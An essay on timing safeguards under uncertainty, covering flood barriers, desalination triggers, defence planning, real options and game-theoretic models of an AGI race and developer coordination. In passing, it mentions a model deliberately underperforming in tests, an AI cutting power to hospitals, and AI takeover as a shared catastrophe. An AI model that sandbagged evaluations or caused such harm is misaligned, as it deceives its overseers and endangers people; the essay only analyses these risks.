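The officials blamed heavier use of the gates than anyone had expected. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, had described the mechanism after the record winter of 2013–14. Defences that are used more wear out sooner, so planners reach the next threshold earlier. Public figures only weakly support this explanation so far. The barrier was approaching its 200th closure in early 2021, and Rosanes gives a total of more than 221. If that total is current, the gates have closed only four or five times a year since then. The officials expect 50 closures a year by 2035, which would be about a tenfold rise in nine years. This is another forecast, though such a rise is possible because closures should increase faster as the sea rises.

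The agency has not publicly adopted the earlier dates. Its director for flood risk, Caroline Douglass, said it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026). The plan sets a date for the agency to choose an option, but spending £20 billion will also depend on ministers, and nobody has yet found the money.

The agency also depends on other people for the cheaper work. It maintains only 12% of the fixed defences, or 39% by length. In London, an 1879 law lets it do work that an owner has neglected and recover the cost, but elsewhere it has no express power to force owners to maintain their walls. Rosanes reports that some of the agency's staff doubt it can get enough landowners to cooperate on the upstream plan. If work on those walls is late, the barrier will have to close more often and will wear out faster.

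Exposure behind the defences grew while the agency was keeping its options open. Between 2009 and the 2021 review, the area's population rose by 14%, to 1.42 million, and the value of its homes rose by 61%, to £321 billion. The number of homes rose by 17%, so higher prices account for most of the increase in value. The agency has objected to ground-floor homes near the barrier, and Greenwich Council's draft plan now proposes taller buildings there. Putting homes on higher floors protects the residents of new flats from shallow flooding, but it doesn't limit how many people will rely on the barrier.

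### Sydney's desalination plant

During a long drought, the government of New South Wales adopted a water plan in 2006 that prepared for a desalination plant for Sydney without committing to build it. Construction would start only if the city's reservoirs fell to about 30% of capacity, a level anyone could check in the newspaper. This was a real option in the strict sense, because the state paid for design and approvals in advance and could avoid the much larger cost of the plant if it rained.

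In February 2007, with storage at about 34% and a state election due in March, the government decided to build. In a 2011 draft report on urban water, the Productivity Commission, which advises Australia's federal government on economic policy, charged that the state had abandoned the options approach before an election. Sydney Water, the state-owned utility, disputed this.

The timing fits the commission's charge, but it doesn't prove a political motive, because storage was close to the trigger. There was also a reasonable engineering case for starting early. Suppose reservoirs fall by 2 percentage points a month and the city needs the new water before they reach 15%. They would fall from 30% to 15% in 7.5 months, but the plant took about three years from the decision to its first water in January 2010.

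That argument also counts against starting from 34%, which would have given the city 9.5 months, only two months more. At that rate both figures were far too low, so the government's early start can't have made the difference between a safe plan and a dangerous one. Either the planners expected a much slower fall, perhaps because of tighter restrictions and emergency supplies, or the original trigger was badly placed.

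The state had a second chance to wait when heavy rain in June 2007 lifted storage above half of capacity, before Sydney Water signed the main construction contract for the desalination plant that July. By the logic of the 2006 plan, the state should at least have reconsidered, because the rain gave it more time to decide and most of the money was still unspent. But the government had already promised voters a plant. Reservoirs were full by 2012 and the plant stopped, although the city needed it again in the drought of 2019.

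The decision could have been right even though it rained later, just as insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down. The fair criticism is that the government departed from its own decision rule, Sydney's trigger, which neither required anyone to wait nor set a penalty for departing from it.

Waiting could have saved a lot of money elsewhere in Australia. The commission estimated that building desalination plants for Melbourne and Perth would cost up to A$4.2 billion more over 20 years than using cheaper sources. Melbourne's plant was finished in 2012 and sent the city no water until 2017. Perth's rivers and dams have continued to dry up, and the city has used its plants heavily. The estimate comes from a model and depends on future rainfall and on whether cheaper sources, such as water bought from farmers, were available. It also measures the effect of choosing desalination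 over other sources, so it can't show how much Sydney lost by departing from its trigger.

### Iridium and Globalstar

Two satellite telephone companies of the 1990s did not build their networks in stages. Iridium, backed by the electronics company Motorola, launched 66 satellites at a cost of about $5 billion before it had any paying customers. It began service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy nine months later, with only tens of thousands of subscribers. Ordinary mobile phones had become cheap and common while Iridium was building its network. Globalstar launched 48 satellites plus spares and filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

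Satellite networks are harder to build in stages than housing estates. Half of Iridium's satellites, in the same low orbits, would have left gaps in coverage, and few people would pay for a phone that works intermittently. In 2004 the engineers Olivier de Weck, Richard de Neufville and Mathieu Chaize examined how a company could begin with fewer satellites in higher orbits, where each one covers more ground, then launch more and move the first ones to new positions as demand grew. They simulated demand that rose and fell at random, with a company that expanded only when it ran short of capacity. In the simulations, staging cut expected life-cycle cost by about 30% compared with building the full network at once.

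That figure is an average over many simulated levels of demand. With demand as low as it turned out to be, the company would never have launched the later stages and would have saved more. But satellites that can change orbit need extra fuel and more adaptable equipment, and the cost of these would reduce the saving.

This is much weaker evidence than the Thames or Sydney provides, because nobody carried out the plan. The simulated company has no investors who want global service by a promised date, and no managers whose careers depend on the full network. Researchers also chose the case after the companies had failed. If they had studied a network that sold all its capacity in the first year, staging would have looked like a way to lose customers. Iridium's bankruptcy is good evidence that full deployment can be ruinous when a demand forecast is wrong, but it does little to show that a real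 company with a staged design would have been patient enough to use it.

### Info-gap studies of water and floods

Engineers have applied info-gap analysis to infrastructure for well over a decade. In 2010, Hine and Hall used it to examine flood-management choices when both the river model and the estimated frequency of floods were uncertain. Later studies by Matrosov, Roach and their colleagues compared water-supply plans.

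These studies examine hypothetical decisions. There is no well-documented case of a water company or flood agency choosing a scheme because it had higher info-gap robustness than the alternatives. This isn't evidence against the mathematics, and managers may have learned something from the exercise that they never wrote down. But it means people can't compare the method's rule with what its users later did, as they can with the Thames plan.

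Info-gap analysis would still be useful on the Thames for testing the decision date, a narrower purpose than ranking schemes. The agency plans to choose in 2040 and to have the result working in 2070, which allows 30 years. If the barrier takes all 30, the plan fails when the need arrives even one year early, so it has zero robustness to an error in the date. Choosing in 2035 would allow for a need that came five years early, and choosing in 2030 would allow for ten. Only one number is in doubt, so the calculation avoids most of the objections to info-gap analysis. It also shows how much margin the agency would gain by giving up ten years of further learning.

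### Setting a trigger by the lead time

The Thames and Sydney cases lead to the same rule. If a safeguard takes a time L to build and people need it at time N, they must decide no later than N − L. Planners who don't know N can watch a quantity that approaches a dangerous level, and put the trigger far enough away to leave time for the work. For a quantity that falls, such as water in a reservoir,

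trigger = lowest safe level + rate of fall × (lead time + time to notice and decide).

For a quantity that rises, planners subtract the second part from the highest safe level. They should use the fastest rate they think they may face, because with an average rate the safeguard would be late about half the time.

Applied to Sydney, with 15% as the lowest safe level and no delay in deciding, the rule gives these triggers:

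| Fall in storage per month | Trigger if the plant takes 36 months | Trigger if it takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 33% | 27% |
| 1 point | 51% | 39% |
| 2 points | 87% | 63% |

A trigger of 30% with a three-year lead time is safe only if storage falls by no more than about 0.4 percentage points a month on average. A trigger of 87% would be far too high, since the city would start building a plant in almost any dry year. No trigger avoids both shortages and false alarms, but cutting the lead time by a year reduces the risk of both. So does slowing the fall in storage, for example by restricting water use.

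The time it takes to notice a change can matter as much as the time it takes to build. The Thames planners review their indicators every five years, so a change that begins just after one review could go without a formal response until the next. That delay is short compared with a 30-year project, but it would be far too long for a reservoir that could empty in two years.

Long lead times also create a problem that better monitoring can't solve. If the average number of barrier closures a year doubled every ten years, a lead time of 30 years would require the agency to act when the average reached about six, because three more doublings would take it to 50. The average up to 2020 was already about five. Closures have varied so much from year to year that statisticians might need decades to distinguish an average of six from an average of five, and by then the deadline would have passed. The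 agency therefore has to rely on projections. The longer a safeguard takes, the earlier its trigger must be, and the less evidence there will be by then about whether the safeguard will be needed.

Planners who want to depend less on forecasts should therefore look first for ways to shorten the lead time, much of which may pass before construction begins. Pressure for the original Thames Barrier began after the flood of 1953, and the government chose a site in the late 1960s. Construction started in 1974, 21 years after the flood, and the gates went into service eight years later, in 1982.

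## What happened when defence planners used them

Unlike a river, a military opponent can study a defence and attack where it is weakest. People who misuse AI models can do the same, so in this respect defence planning is a closer comparison for AI developers than flood control. Its results are harder to judge, though, because planners keep many decisions secret and may never fight the wars they prepare for.

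### Planning without a named enemy

During the 1990s, the US Department of Defense planned its forces around two large regional wars, one in Northeast Asia and one in Southwest Asia. At the end of September 2001, its *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* announced a different approach, called capabilities-based planning. The department argued that nobody could know which countries or groups would threaten the United States decades later, but that planners could anticipate how an opponent might fight. They would then build a mix of forces that could cope with many kinds of war in many places.

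The department wanted to correct a real weakness. A force designed for one expected war can do badly in a slightly different one. Davis, a RAND analyst who helped develop the approach, describes a chart that senior officials saw in the 1990s (Davis 2012). It showed that US forces would probably fail if an enemy attacked with little warning. It also showed that adding even fairly small forces that could arrive quickly with precision weapons would make success possible in many of those cases, if other circumstances were favourable. Planners who tested the new forces only against the standard scenario would have missed most of this benefit.

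The approach still relied on a forecast. During the review, a senior official argued that the enemy's identity was unclear but its capabilities were predictable, giving as examples terrorism, ballistic missiles, cyberwarfare and efforts to keep US forces out of a region (DVIDS, *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says*). Capability thresholds for AI models depend on the same kind of forecast.

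In *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (USNI News, 2015), a critic called the approach "intellectually lazy" because it let planners avoid studying a real adversary. Davis partly agrees. He concedes that in the early years officials refused to discuss scenarios involving particular adversaries and often avoided the choices needed to stay within the budget. He thinks practice later improved.

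The budget problem is harder to fix. Staff who plan for two specified wars can work out roughly how many ships and divisions are enough. A list of things that some enemy might do can always be extended, so somebody must decide which dangers not to prepare for. That requires the judgement planners had hoped to avoid, about how likely and how damaging each danger is.

Loeb (2005), in a dissertation for RAND's graduate school, found that planners still predicted demand for guided munitions from a few specific scenarios and gave cost too little weight. Robert Gates, who became defence secretary in late 2006, returned to planning mainly against specific, current dangers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* describes this as more or less explicitly abandoning the 2001 policy. Davis instead credits Gates with rebalancing a portfolio that had concentrated on conventional wars.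 Both descriptions can be right, since a planner can prepare for specific enemies and still spread the money more widely.

Returning to scenarios would not have solved every problem. In a study for the US Army War College, Fitzsimmons blames the department's bureaucracy, along with uncertainty and complexity, for undermining its scenario planning. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq do not show whether the 2001 change was an improvement, because nobody knows what forces the older method would have produced.

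### Assumption-based planning for the US Army

RAND developed another method for the Army around the end of the Cold War, when long-range forecasts had become especially unreliable. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how to apply it to an existing plan. Planners list the important assumptions that must remain true for the plan to work, then identify those that a plausible event could break within the planning period. For each of these, they choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption is weakening. They also choose shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails.

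The team tried this on the Army's plans for fighting 25 to 30 years ahead and found 23 assumptions. It then asked 16 experts to imagine waking after a 30-year sleep, to find out what might make those assumptions fail. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before deciding what the Army should do in it. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible, without requiring anyone to predict which would happen. The team then took four vulnerable assumptions to a workshop, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would stay effective.

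The workshop participants chose signposts for that assumption fairly easily. An opponent normally has to demonstrate a countermeasure before putting it into service, and the interval gives some warning. They had much more trouble with the assumption that the Army would keep its leading role in global stability, because no single event would clearly show it losing that role. Opponents can also fake signposts, so Dewar and colleagues prefer ones that are hard to misrepresent. AI developers have a similar problem when a model deliberately underperforms in a test.

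To decide whether an action can wait, planners ask whether they will get a warning and whether it will come early enough. Even when they expect no warning, they can wait if the action would work quickly after the assumption fails. Otherwise they should consider acting now. This extends the lead-time rule from the Thames to dangers that nobody can monitor. Dewar and colleagues cite the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, in which anti-tank weapons came as a surprise, and conclude that planners need some hedges in place before any signpost appears.

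Hedging against a danger can also provoke it. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where it is best to stand still and look fierce because backing away to get a head start may invite an attack. Similarly, a government that visibly prepares to lose an ally or a technological lead may encourage its rivals, a problem flood planners never have.

Dewar and colleagues write that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and that even years of following one plan would not help without a rival plan to compare it with. So they judged the method by whether planners found it useful, and staff working on Army doctrine and personnel did use it. That is a weak test, because planners can like a method that doesn't improve their decisions.

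Their best example of a good result comes from an oil company, Royal Dutch/Shell, which considered what would happen if oil prices fell and declined to buy other oil companies at high prices. When prices collapsed, it could buy reserves for half of what they had cost six months earlier. But Shell used its own scenario method, and the story comes from Peter Schwartz, who had led its scenario planning.

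Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) later applied the method to Force XXI, the Army's plan for the next century. The plan was incomplete, so they had to add a step to try to connect its assumptions about the future with the actions it recommended. This check was useful because if a plan's actions don't follow from its assumptions, nobody will know what to change when an assumption fails. But there is no public evidence that the Army fought or equipped itself better as a result.

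### The Littoral Combat Ship

The US Navy designed the Littoral Combat Ship for shallow water near coasts, with a hull that could carry any one of three equipment packages, for fighting small boats, hunting submarines or clearing mines. The Navy expected to swap packages within days. In real-options terms, it was paying for an option to switch.

The Navy originally planned to experiment with two prototypes but soon committed itself to more than 50 ships. Francis (2016) of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, told senators that the Navy had chosen to "buy before you fly". The table combines figures from his testimony, *Littoral Combat Ship and Frigate*, with later ones from GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022).

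| | Early expectation | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | 55 | 35 |
| Cost of each ship without its package, in 2005 dollars | $220 million | $478 million by 2016 |
| All three packages ready for initial use | 2010 | Two still not ready in February 2021 |
| Time out of action to exchange packages | A matter of days | 12 to 29 days |
| Cost of operating 35 ships for 25 years, in 2019 dollars | $38 billion (2011 estimate) | More than $60 billion (2018 estimate) |

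For years the Navy had few modules to switch to. The packages consisted of 12 modules, but by 2021 the Navy had developed, tested and deployed only four, all for fighting other surface vessels. It had already spent more than $28 billion on developing and building 32 ships.

Switching also took too long. Sailors could exchange the equipment within 72 hours if everything and everyone they needed was already in the region, but the ship could be unavailable for up to 29 days. A ship that changed packages twice in a six-month deployment would lose between 24 and 58 days, or roughly 13% to 32% of its time. Navy officials doubted that returning to port for an exchange was practical, according to gCaptain's *Unreleased GAO Report Deals Latest Blow to Troubled LCS Program*.

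The Navy also planned to buy few spare packages. In 2013 it planned to buy 52 ships and 64 packages (GAO, *Navy Shipbuilding*, 2013), so with one package aboard every ship, only 12 would have been left for exchanges.

The crews became a further obstacle to changing packages. After several engine failures, a Navy review in 2016 recommended merging each ship's core crew with the specialists who ran its package. The Navy now gives each ship a 70-person crew that concentrates on one kind of mission. This was a sensible way to improve training, but a ship with new equipment would also need new people or a retrained crew. The Congressional Research Service (2017) told lawmakers that, under the Navy's latest plans, a ship might change packages rarely or never.

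In 2022 the Navy moved to cancel the anti-submarine package. Military Times' *Navy effort to cancel LCS mission package triggers new cost breach* (2022) reports that the package had performed poorly in tests, and that the head of the Navy expected a new class of frigates to hunt submarines better. The Navy cancelled most of those frigates in November 2025. Abandoning the package didn't recover the money already spent on it. Breaking Defense (2022) reports that the average cost of a package, including development, rose to 37.3% above the original baseline, partly because the programme would now produce fewer packages.

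The mine-clearing package reached initial use in 2023. The Navy had intended the new ships to replace its older minesweepers, and in 2025 it retired the four older ships it kept in the Middle East. By March 2026 it needed to counter Iranian mines. It still had several ways to do so, according to *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines* (Ceder, 2026), but it had given up a proven fallback before trying the replacement in a war.

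The Navy also retired two of its new littoral combat ships after less than ten years, although it expected such ships to serve for 25 (Correll, *Navy mothballs, commissions littoral combat ships back-to-back*, 2023). It later reversed its plan to discard the rest early and chose to upgrade many of them, according to StrategyPage's *The Last Littoral Combat Ship* (2026).

These failures show how an analyst can overvalue an option. The Navy never had a ship with a working alternative, a trained crew and a three-day exchange, so a calculation that assumes all three overstates the ship's value. The failures don't show that flexibility is worthless, because commanders hardly had a chance to use it.

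### The F-35

The Pentagon had two ways to keep its options open on the F-35 fighter, originally called the Joint Strike Fighter. It could pay for competition between contractors, or for the right to change contractors later. Davis reports that RAND researchers calculated in 2001 that competition would have to save 30% to break even. They also doubted the value of being able to change contractors later, because technology was moving so fast that the design might be out of date by then. The Pentagon gave the whole contract to Lockheed Martin that October, though it isn't clear how much the study influenced the choice.

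The other chance was to test the aircraft before buying many of them. The F-35 first flew in December 2006, and the Pentagon began ordering production aircraft the next year. Managers expected computer simulations to reveal most design faults early, but more kept appearing in flight tests. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of procurement, called this overlap of testing and production "acquisition malpractice". By 2013 the estimated cost of retrofitting early aircraft was about $1.7 billion. The Pentagon approved full-rate production only in March 2024, after Lockheed Martin had delivered almost 1,000 aircraft.

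In 2013 the services planned to buy about 290 F-35s for $58 billion before flight testing ended, and retrofits would have added only about 3% to that cost. A buyer who badly needed the aircraft could reasonably accept that. The estimate is good evidence of what early production cost in repairs, but it covers only faults that engineers can correct. It also leaves out the time aircraft spend out of service and the loss of any realistic chance to cancel the project. By the time testing showed how serious the faults were, several countries' air forces and thousands of jobs depended on the F-35.

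### Choosing munitions without agreed odds

RAND later applied robust decision making, which Lempert describes as partly based on assumption-based planning, to a question that Loeb had also studied. An air force has to decide how many of each type of bomb and missile to buy years before it knows its targets. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016), Lempert, Warren and colleagues built a fast model that assigns weapons to targets and ran it inside a program that generates possible futures, each a 20-year series of military campaigns. They tested different purchasing strategies across many thousands of these futures without first agreeing on how likely each war was.

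The planners found a strategy that held up well across the futures they considered. Its success depended on both the weapons it listed and the rules for replacing weapons after each campaign.

For example, suppose an air force has 500 long-range and 500 short-range weapons. It uses 400 long-range and 100 short-range weapons in its first campaign, and can buy 300 more weapons before the next.

| Rule for the 300 purchases | Long-range stock | Short-range stock |
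|---|---|---|
| Buy equal numbers, as in the original stock | 250 | 550 |
| Replace only the long-range weapons | 400 | 400 |

Only the second rule provides enough long-range weapons if the next campaign is like the first. But if the next enemy has learned to keep its targets close to the front, and the air force needs 500 short-range weapons, only the first rule provides enough of them. The starting stock is the same in both cases, so an analyst who compared only starting stocks would miss the important decision, which is the choice of rule.

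Lempert and colleagues presented the study as a proof of concept and discussed how the Pentagon might use the method in its existing planning. There is no public record of the Pentagon buying a different mix of weapons because of it. The study shows that analysts can examine a large defence purchase without agreeing on the odds of different futures, but not that weapons chosen this way would do better in a war.

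### Info-gap analysis in security

Moffitt, Stranlund and Field used info-gap analysis in 2005 to study how many shipping containers a port should inspect for a terrorist weapon when nobody knows the chance of an attack. Inspecting more containers always makes a successful attack less likely, but they found that it doesn't always make the policy more robust, because the requirement they set covered the cost of inspections as well as attacks.

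Suppose 1,000 containers arrive, each inspection costs 1, and a successful attack would cost 1 million. One container may hold a weapon, with probability p, and an inspector who opens it will always find the weapon. If the port inspects n containers at random, its expected total cost is

n + 1,000,000p(1 − n/1,000).

The table shows the highest p at which the port still meets a limit on that total.

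| Containers inspected | Highest p with a limit of 500 | Highest p with a limit of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 400 | About 0.017% | About 0.27% |
| 900 | Cannot meet the limit | 1.1% |

With the lower limit, the most robust policy is to inspect nothing, but with the higher one, more inspections always help. The recommendation changes at a limit of 1,000, the cost of inspecting every container. As in the release decision, the requirement determines which choice is more robust. Setting separate limits for the cost of inspections and the chance of a successful attack would be safer.

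This calculation also treats the chance of an attack, p, as unknown but fixed. A terrorist who learns that one port inspects 900 containers may switch to another, lowering p at the first port and raising it at the second. Info-gap analysts could model this, but they would need to estimate how attackers respond, which is harder than choosing a range for p.

François Hemez of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, worked with Ben-Haim on a more technical use, judging a computer model of a mechanical impact against test results when some of the physics is uncertain. Engineers can adjust such a model until it matches the tests very closely, but a model chosen for its perfect match has no robustness to errors in its assumptions. The same "zeroing" affects a requirement set at the best estimate. This loss of robustness is a useful warning for weapons engineers, who can't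 run a full nuclear test to check their models.

*Info-gap Theory of Decision*, a page from Ben-Haim's university, the Technion, lists homeland security among the theory's applications but names no agency that uses it. There is no public record of a port changing its inspections, or a laboratory approving a weapon, because of an info-gap result. Some agencies may have acted on such results in secret, but outsiders can't count that possibility as evidence.

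### Flexibility that crews use

Crews routinely use another of the Navy's flexible designs, the Mark 41 launcher, which many of its warships have carried since 1986. The launcher is a grid of cells that can hold missiles for use against aircraft, submarines or targets on land. Before a deployment, the Navy can load a different mix for the expected mission without changing the crew. Most of the missiles were already in service or well advanced in development when the ship was built. A captain with several types aboard can also respond to a surprise without returning to port.

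The Littoral Combat Ship needed new equipment, different specialists and up to a month out of action to gain similar flexibility, and opponents could have exploited that delay. The launcher also has limits, since crews normally have to reload it in port. The Navy did not choose the launcher because of a published option valuation, so the comparison supports a rule about design more than any of the formal methods. Before paying for the ability to switch, planners should make the switch at least once, with the people who would have to do it in an emergency.

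## Whether waiting survives competition

In the real-options examples, the opportunity was still there after the wait. Pindyck describes a company that could build a widget factory now for an expected gain of $300, or keep the option to decide in a year, which was worth $386. But an AI developer that waits may find that a rival has moved first.

Suppose a rival might take the whole widget market during that year, which would make the option worthless. If the chance of this is q, waiting is worth 386(1 − q). The company should wait only if q is below about 22%.

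### Two companies and one market

The rival may be making the same calculation. Suppose two companies could each build the factory, but the market has room for only one. If both wait, each has an even chance of getting the option next year. If both try to build now, each has an even chance of getting the site. The table shows what one company can expect.

| | Rival waits | Rival builds now |
|---|---|---|
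| Company waits | $193 | $0 |
| Company builds now | $300 | $150 |

Each company does better by building now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore try to build, and each expects $150 instead of the $193 it would expect if both waited. Together they lose $86, which is what the ability to wait was worth to them.

Greater uncertainty can restore the value of waiting. If next year's price will be either $200 or nothing, the option is worth about $636. Half of that is $318, which is more than the $300 from building first, so each company should wait if it expects the other to. In 2002, the economist Helen Weeds found a similar result for research races and compared the companies to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint.

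### Tan's model of the AI race

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) examines a race between two competitors to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. One competitor's failure could ruin both, whereas a widget company can lose only what it invests. The formulas here follow Tan's May 2026 revision, retitled *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

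There are two players, such as the United States and China. The leader deploys AGI first, at a cost of I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, and the follower gets a share S of that value. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. Their expected results are

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, D is 1,000, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gains nothing. The leader then expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so a player who is sure the rival is about to deploy would rather deploy first.

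Tan calls the values of V for which this happens the "suicide region". It starts where leading becomes better than following, at I/[(1 − 2S)π], and ends where leading becomes profitable, at [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. In the example, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5.

The expected loss from ruin is the same for both players, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. If D doubles to 2,000, the leader expects to lose 330 and the follower 400, so leading is still better by 70. Doubling D only widens the suicide region, which now extends to 512.5.

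For the same reason, Tan expects a partial disaster, such as an AI system cutting power to hospitals, to have little effect on the race. The disaster might convince both players that D is larger than they thought, but D doesn't affect the comparison. It could speed up the race if one player thinks its system is safer. If that player puts its chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 60%, going first avoids an expected loss of 200 when D is 1,000, and 400 when D is 2,000. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used the same two percentages to argue that Anthropic would be making a bad bet if it stopped alone.

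### The assumptions behind the result

The follower loses 200 only if the rival deploys. If neither player deploys, both get 0, which is much better than losing 130. So if each player expects the other to wait, both should wait.

Suppose a player thinks there is a probability q that the rival will deploy. Waiting then has an expected loss of 200q, so deploying first is better only if q is above 65%. If D doubles, this threshold rises to 82.5%. A larger disaster therefore does deter a player who is unsure what the rival will do.

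Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND reached a similar conclusion in 2025. In their model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model covers the choice before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, each player should expect the other to accelerate. Tan's argument fits spending on research and computing fairly well, but it is less convincing for the final decision to deploy a system with a 20% chance of ruining its owner.

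A long enough lead can also make waiting better, even if the rival is certain to deploy eventually. Tan assumes that the chance of safety, π, rises with years of research, τ, according to π = 1 − e<sup>−λτ</sup>, where λ is the rate of learning. If five years of research gives an 80% chance of safety, six years gives about 86% and seven about 89%. With a two-year lead over the rival, a player who waits expects to lose 105, which is less than the 130 from deploying now. With a one-year lead, the expected loss from waiting is 145, so deploying first is still better. The calculation assumes that the rival spends the extra time on safety.

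Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* identifies this belief as a driver of the competition between the United States and China. The market hasn't worked that way so far. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the leading US companies are usually a few months apart at most, and usually lead Chinese developers by no more than six to twelve months. AGI could change this if it greatly sped up its owner's research, but assuming that it will means relying on a forecast.

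Dropping this assumption does not necessarily end the race. If the follower gets 30% of the prize in the example, the leader expects to lose 154 and the follower 176, so the race continues. It stops only when the follower's share exceeds about 44%.

The assumption of shared ruin fits an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic, but many smaller disasters would hurt the responsible company most, through lawsuits and lost customers. Those private losses don't cancel out, so such a disaster could make that company more careful. The Hugging Face breach gives mixed evidence. By the end of November, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted limits on the pace of progress, but neither had stopped developing stronger models. The breach may not have been the main reason they wanted limits, since *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists the drastic acceleration of AI since the summer as its first concern.

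### The price of restoring caution

Tan's main remedy is a liability that only the leader would pay. The leader would deposit money before deploying and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The money is deposited in advance because there might be no court left to collect it after a catastrophe.

The December draft's formula for the necessary liability fell to zero when the winner takes everything, which is when a leader has the strongest reason to rush. The revised liability is 2D, which makes the leader count the harm to both players. In the original example, 2D is 2,000, and the leader would deploy only if V were above 512.5. A liability of 1,000 would be enough to stop the leader from deploying anywhere in the suicide region.

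Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the rule is more useful for disasters that people would survive. But the deposit could be smaller than the formula suggests. In the equations, the leader pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, whereas under the proposal a leader without a certificate always loses the deposit. A certain loss of 400 deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 2,000, though 400 is still four times the value of the prize.

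The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner in advance to pay out part of its gains. In the example, giving the follower about 49% of the prize would delay deployment as much as a liability of 2,000.

### Experiments with an unknown danger point

The players in Tan's model know the chance of disaster, but AI developers don't know how capable an AI system must be before it becomes dangerous, and this uncertainty makes cooperation harder.

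Suppose ten people can each pay up to 20 into a fund, and each loses 50 if the total falls short of a danger point. If they know the danger point is 100, they can reach it by paying 10 each. Nobody then gains by paying less, because they would save at most 10 and lose 50.

Now suppose the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. Within that range, each extra unit in the fund lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 5 to the whole group but only 0.5 to the person who pays for it, and the unit costs that person 1. Each person would rather leave the payment to others, so the fund stays empty and disaster is certain.

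Barrett and Dannenberg tested this reasoning with groups of people in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). When the groups knew the danger point, their members almost always cooperated enough to avoid it. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when the groups didn't know the danger point. Those groups proposed targets that were too low, pledged less than the targets required, and then paid less than they had pledged.

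Cooperation also depends on how uncertain the danger point is. In the example, if it lies between 80 and 120, each extra unit is worth 1.25 to the person who pays it, so the group can cooperate. Cooperation becomes difficult once the range is wider than 50 units. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested groups on either side of such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply there, as the theory predicted. Better evidence could therefore help developers cooperate even if it doesn't locate the danger exactly. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, even a vague threshold is better than none, because people cooperate even less when they think harm will grow gradually.

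*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies these experiments to AI developers, who disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and can't see how their rivals would respond to it. The comparison is reasonable, although the paper wrongly lists uncertainty about the consequences as a cause of collapse. But the laboratory players were strangers risking small sums, while AI developers negotiate repeatedly and governments could enforce an agreement between them.

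Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and argues that the driver must stop rather than slow down. This is good advice for a single driver, but the experiments suggest why several competing drivers might all ignore it.

### A limit that everyone can locate

Developers could agree on a limit that everyone can measure, even if nobody knows where the danger begins. Each would then know what the others had promised and could see whether they had kept to it.

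But the danger point in the experiments needed no outside enforcement, because everyone lost money if the group missed it. A developer that passes an agreed limit may suffer no harm. Climate negotiators have already tried setting numerical limits. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and ideally to 1.5°C, as Hurlstone, White and Newell note in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, yet countries still emit too much to meet the stricter goal.

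An agreed limit can work if there is a penalty for breaking it. In the example with a danger point between 50 and 150, the group could require everyone to pay 15. Someone who paid nothing would save 15 but would add 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of 7.5. That leaves a net gain of 7.5, so a fine of 8 would be enough to make everyone pay. The group could enforce the rule by checking who had paid, without knowing where the danger point was.

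A measurable limit would probably coordinate developers better than a danger threshold that nobody can locate, if they can check compliance and punish violations. OpenAI's proposed cap on perplexity only partly meets those conditions. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think even a simple version would be useful but worse than other ways to slow progress, partly because developers could game it, as Kaplan also argued. They also report that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies. That difficulty could leave developers unable to agree on who has broken the limit.

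Mengesha also proposes making developers' intentions easier to see. Developers, cloud companies and governments would file plans with a public authority, stating what they would do in particular emergencies. They could post bonds and lose them if they failed to act. Each party would then have better reasons to expect the others to respond, though the scheme wouldn't show where the danger lies.

### Anthropic's six weeks

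Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause partly because it feared losing ground to less careful rivals. It still announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining, the main training run, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the run will start in January at the earliest. Anthropic chose the delay of at least six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

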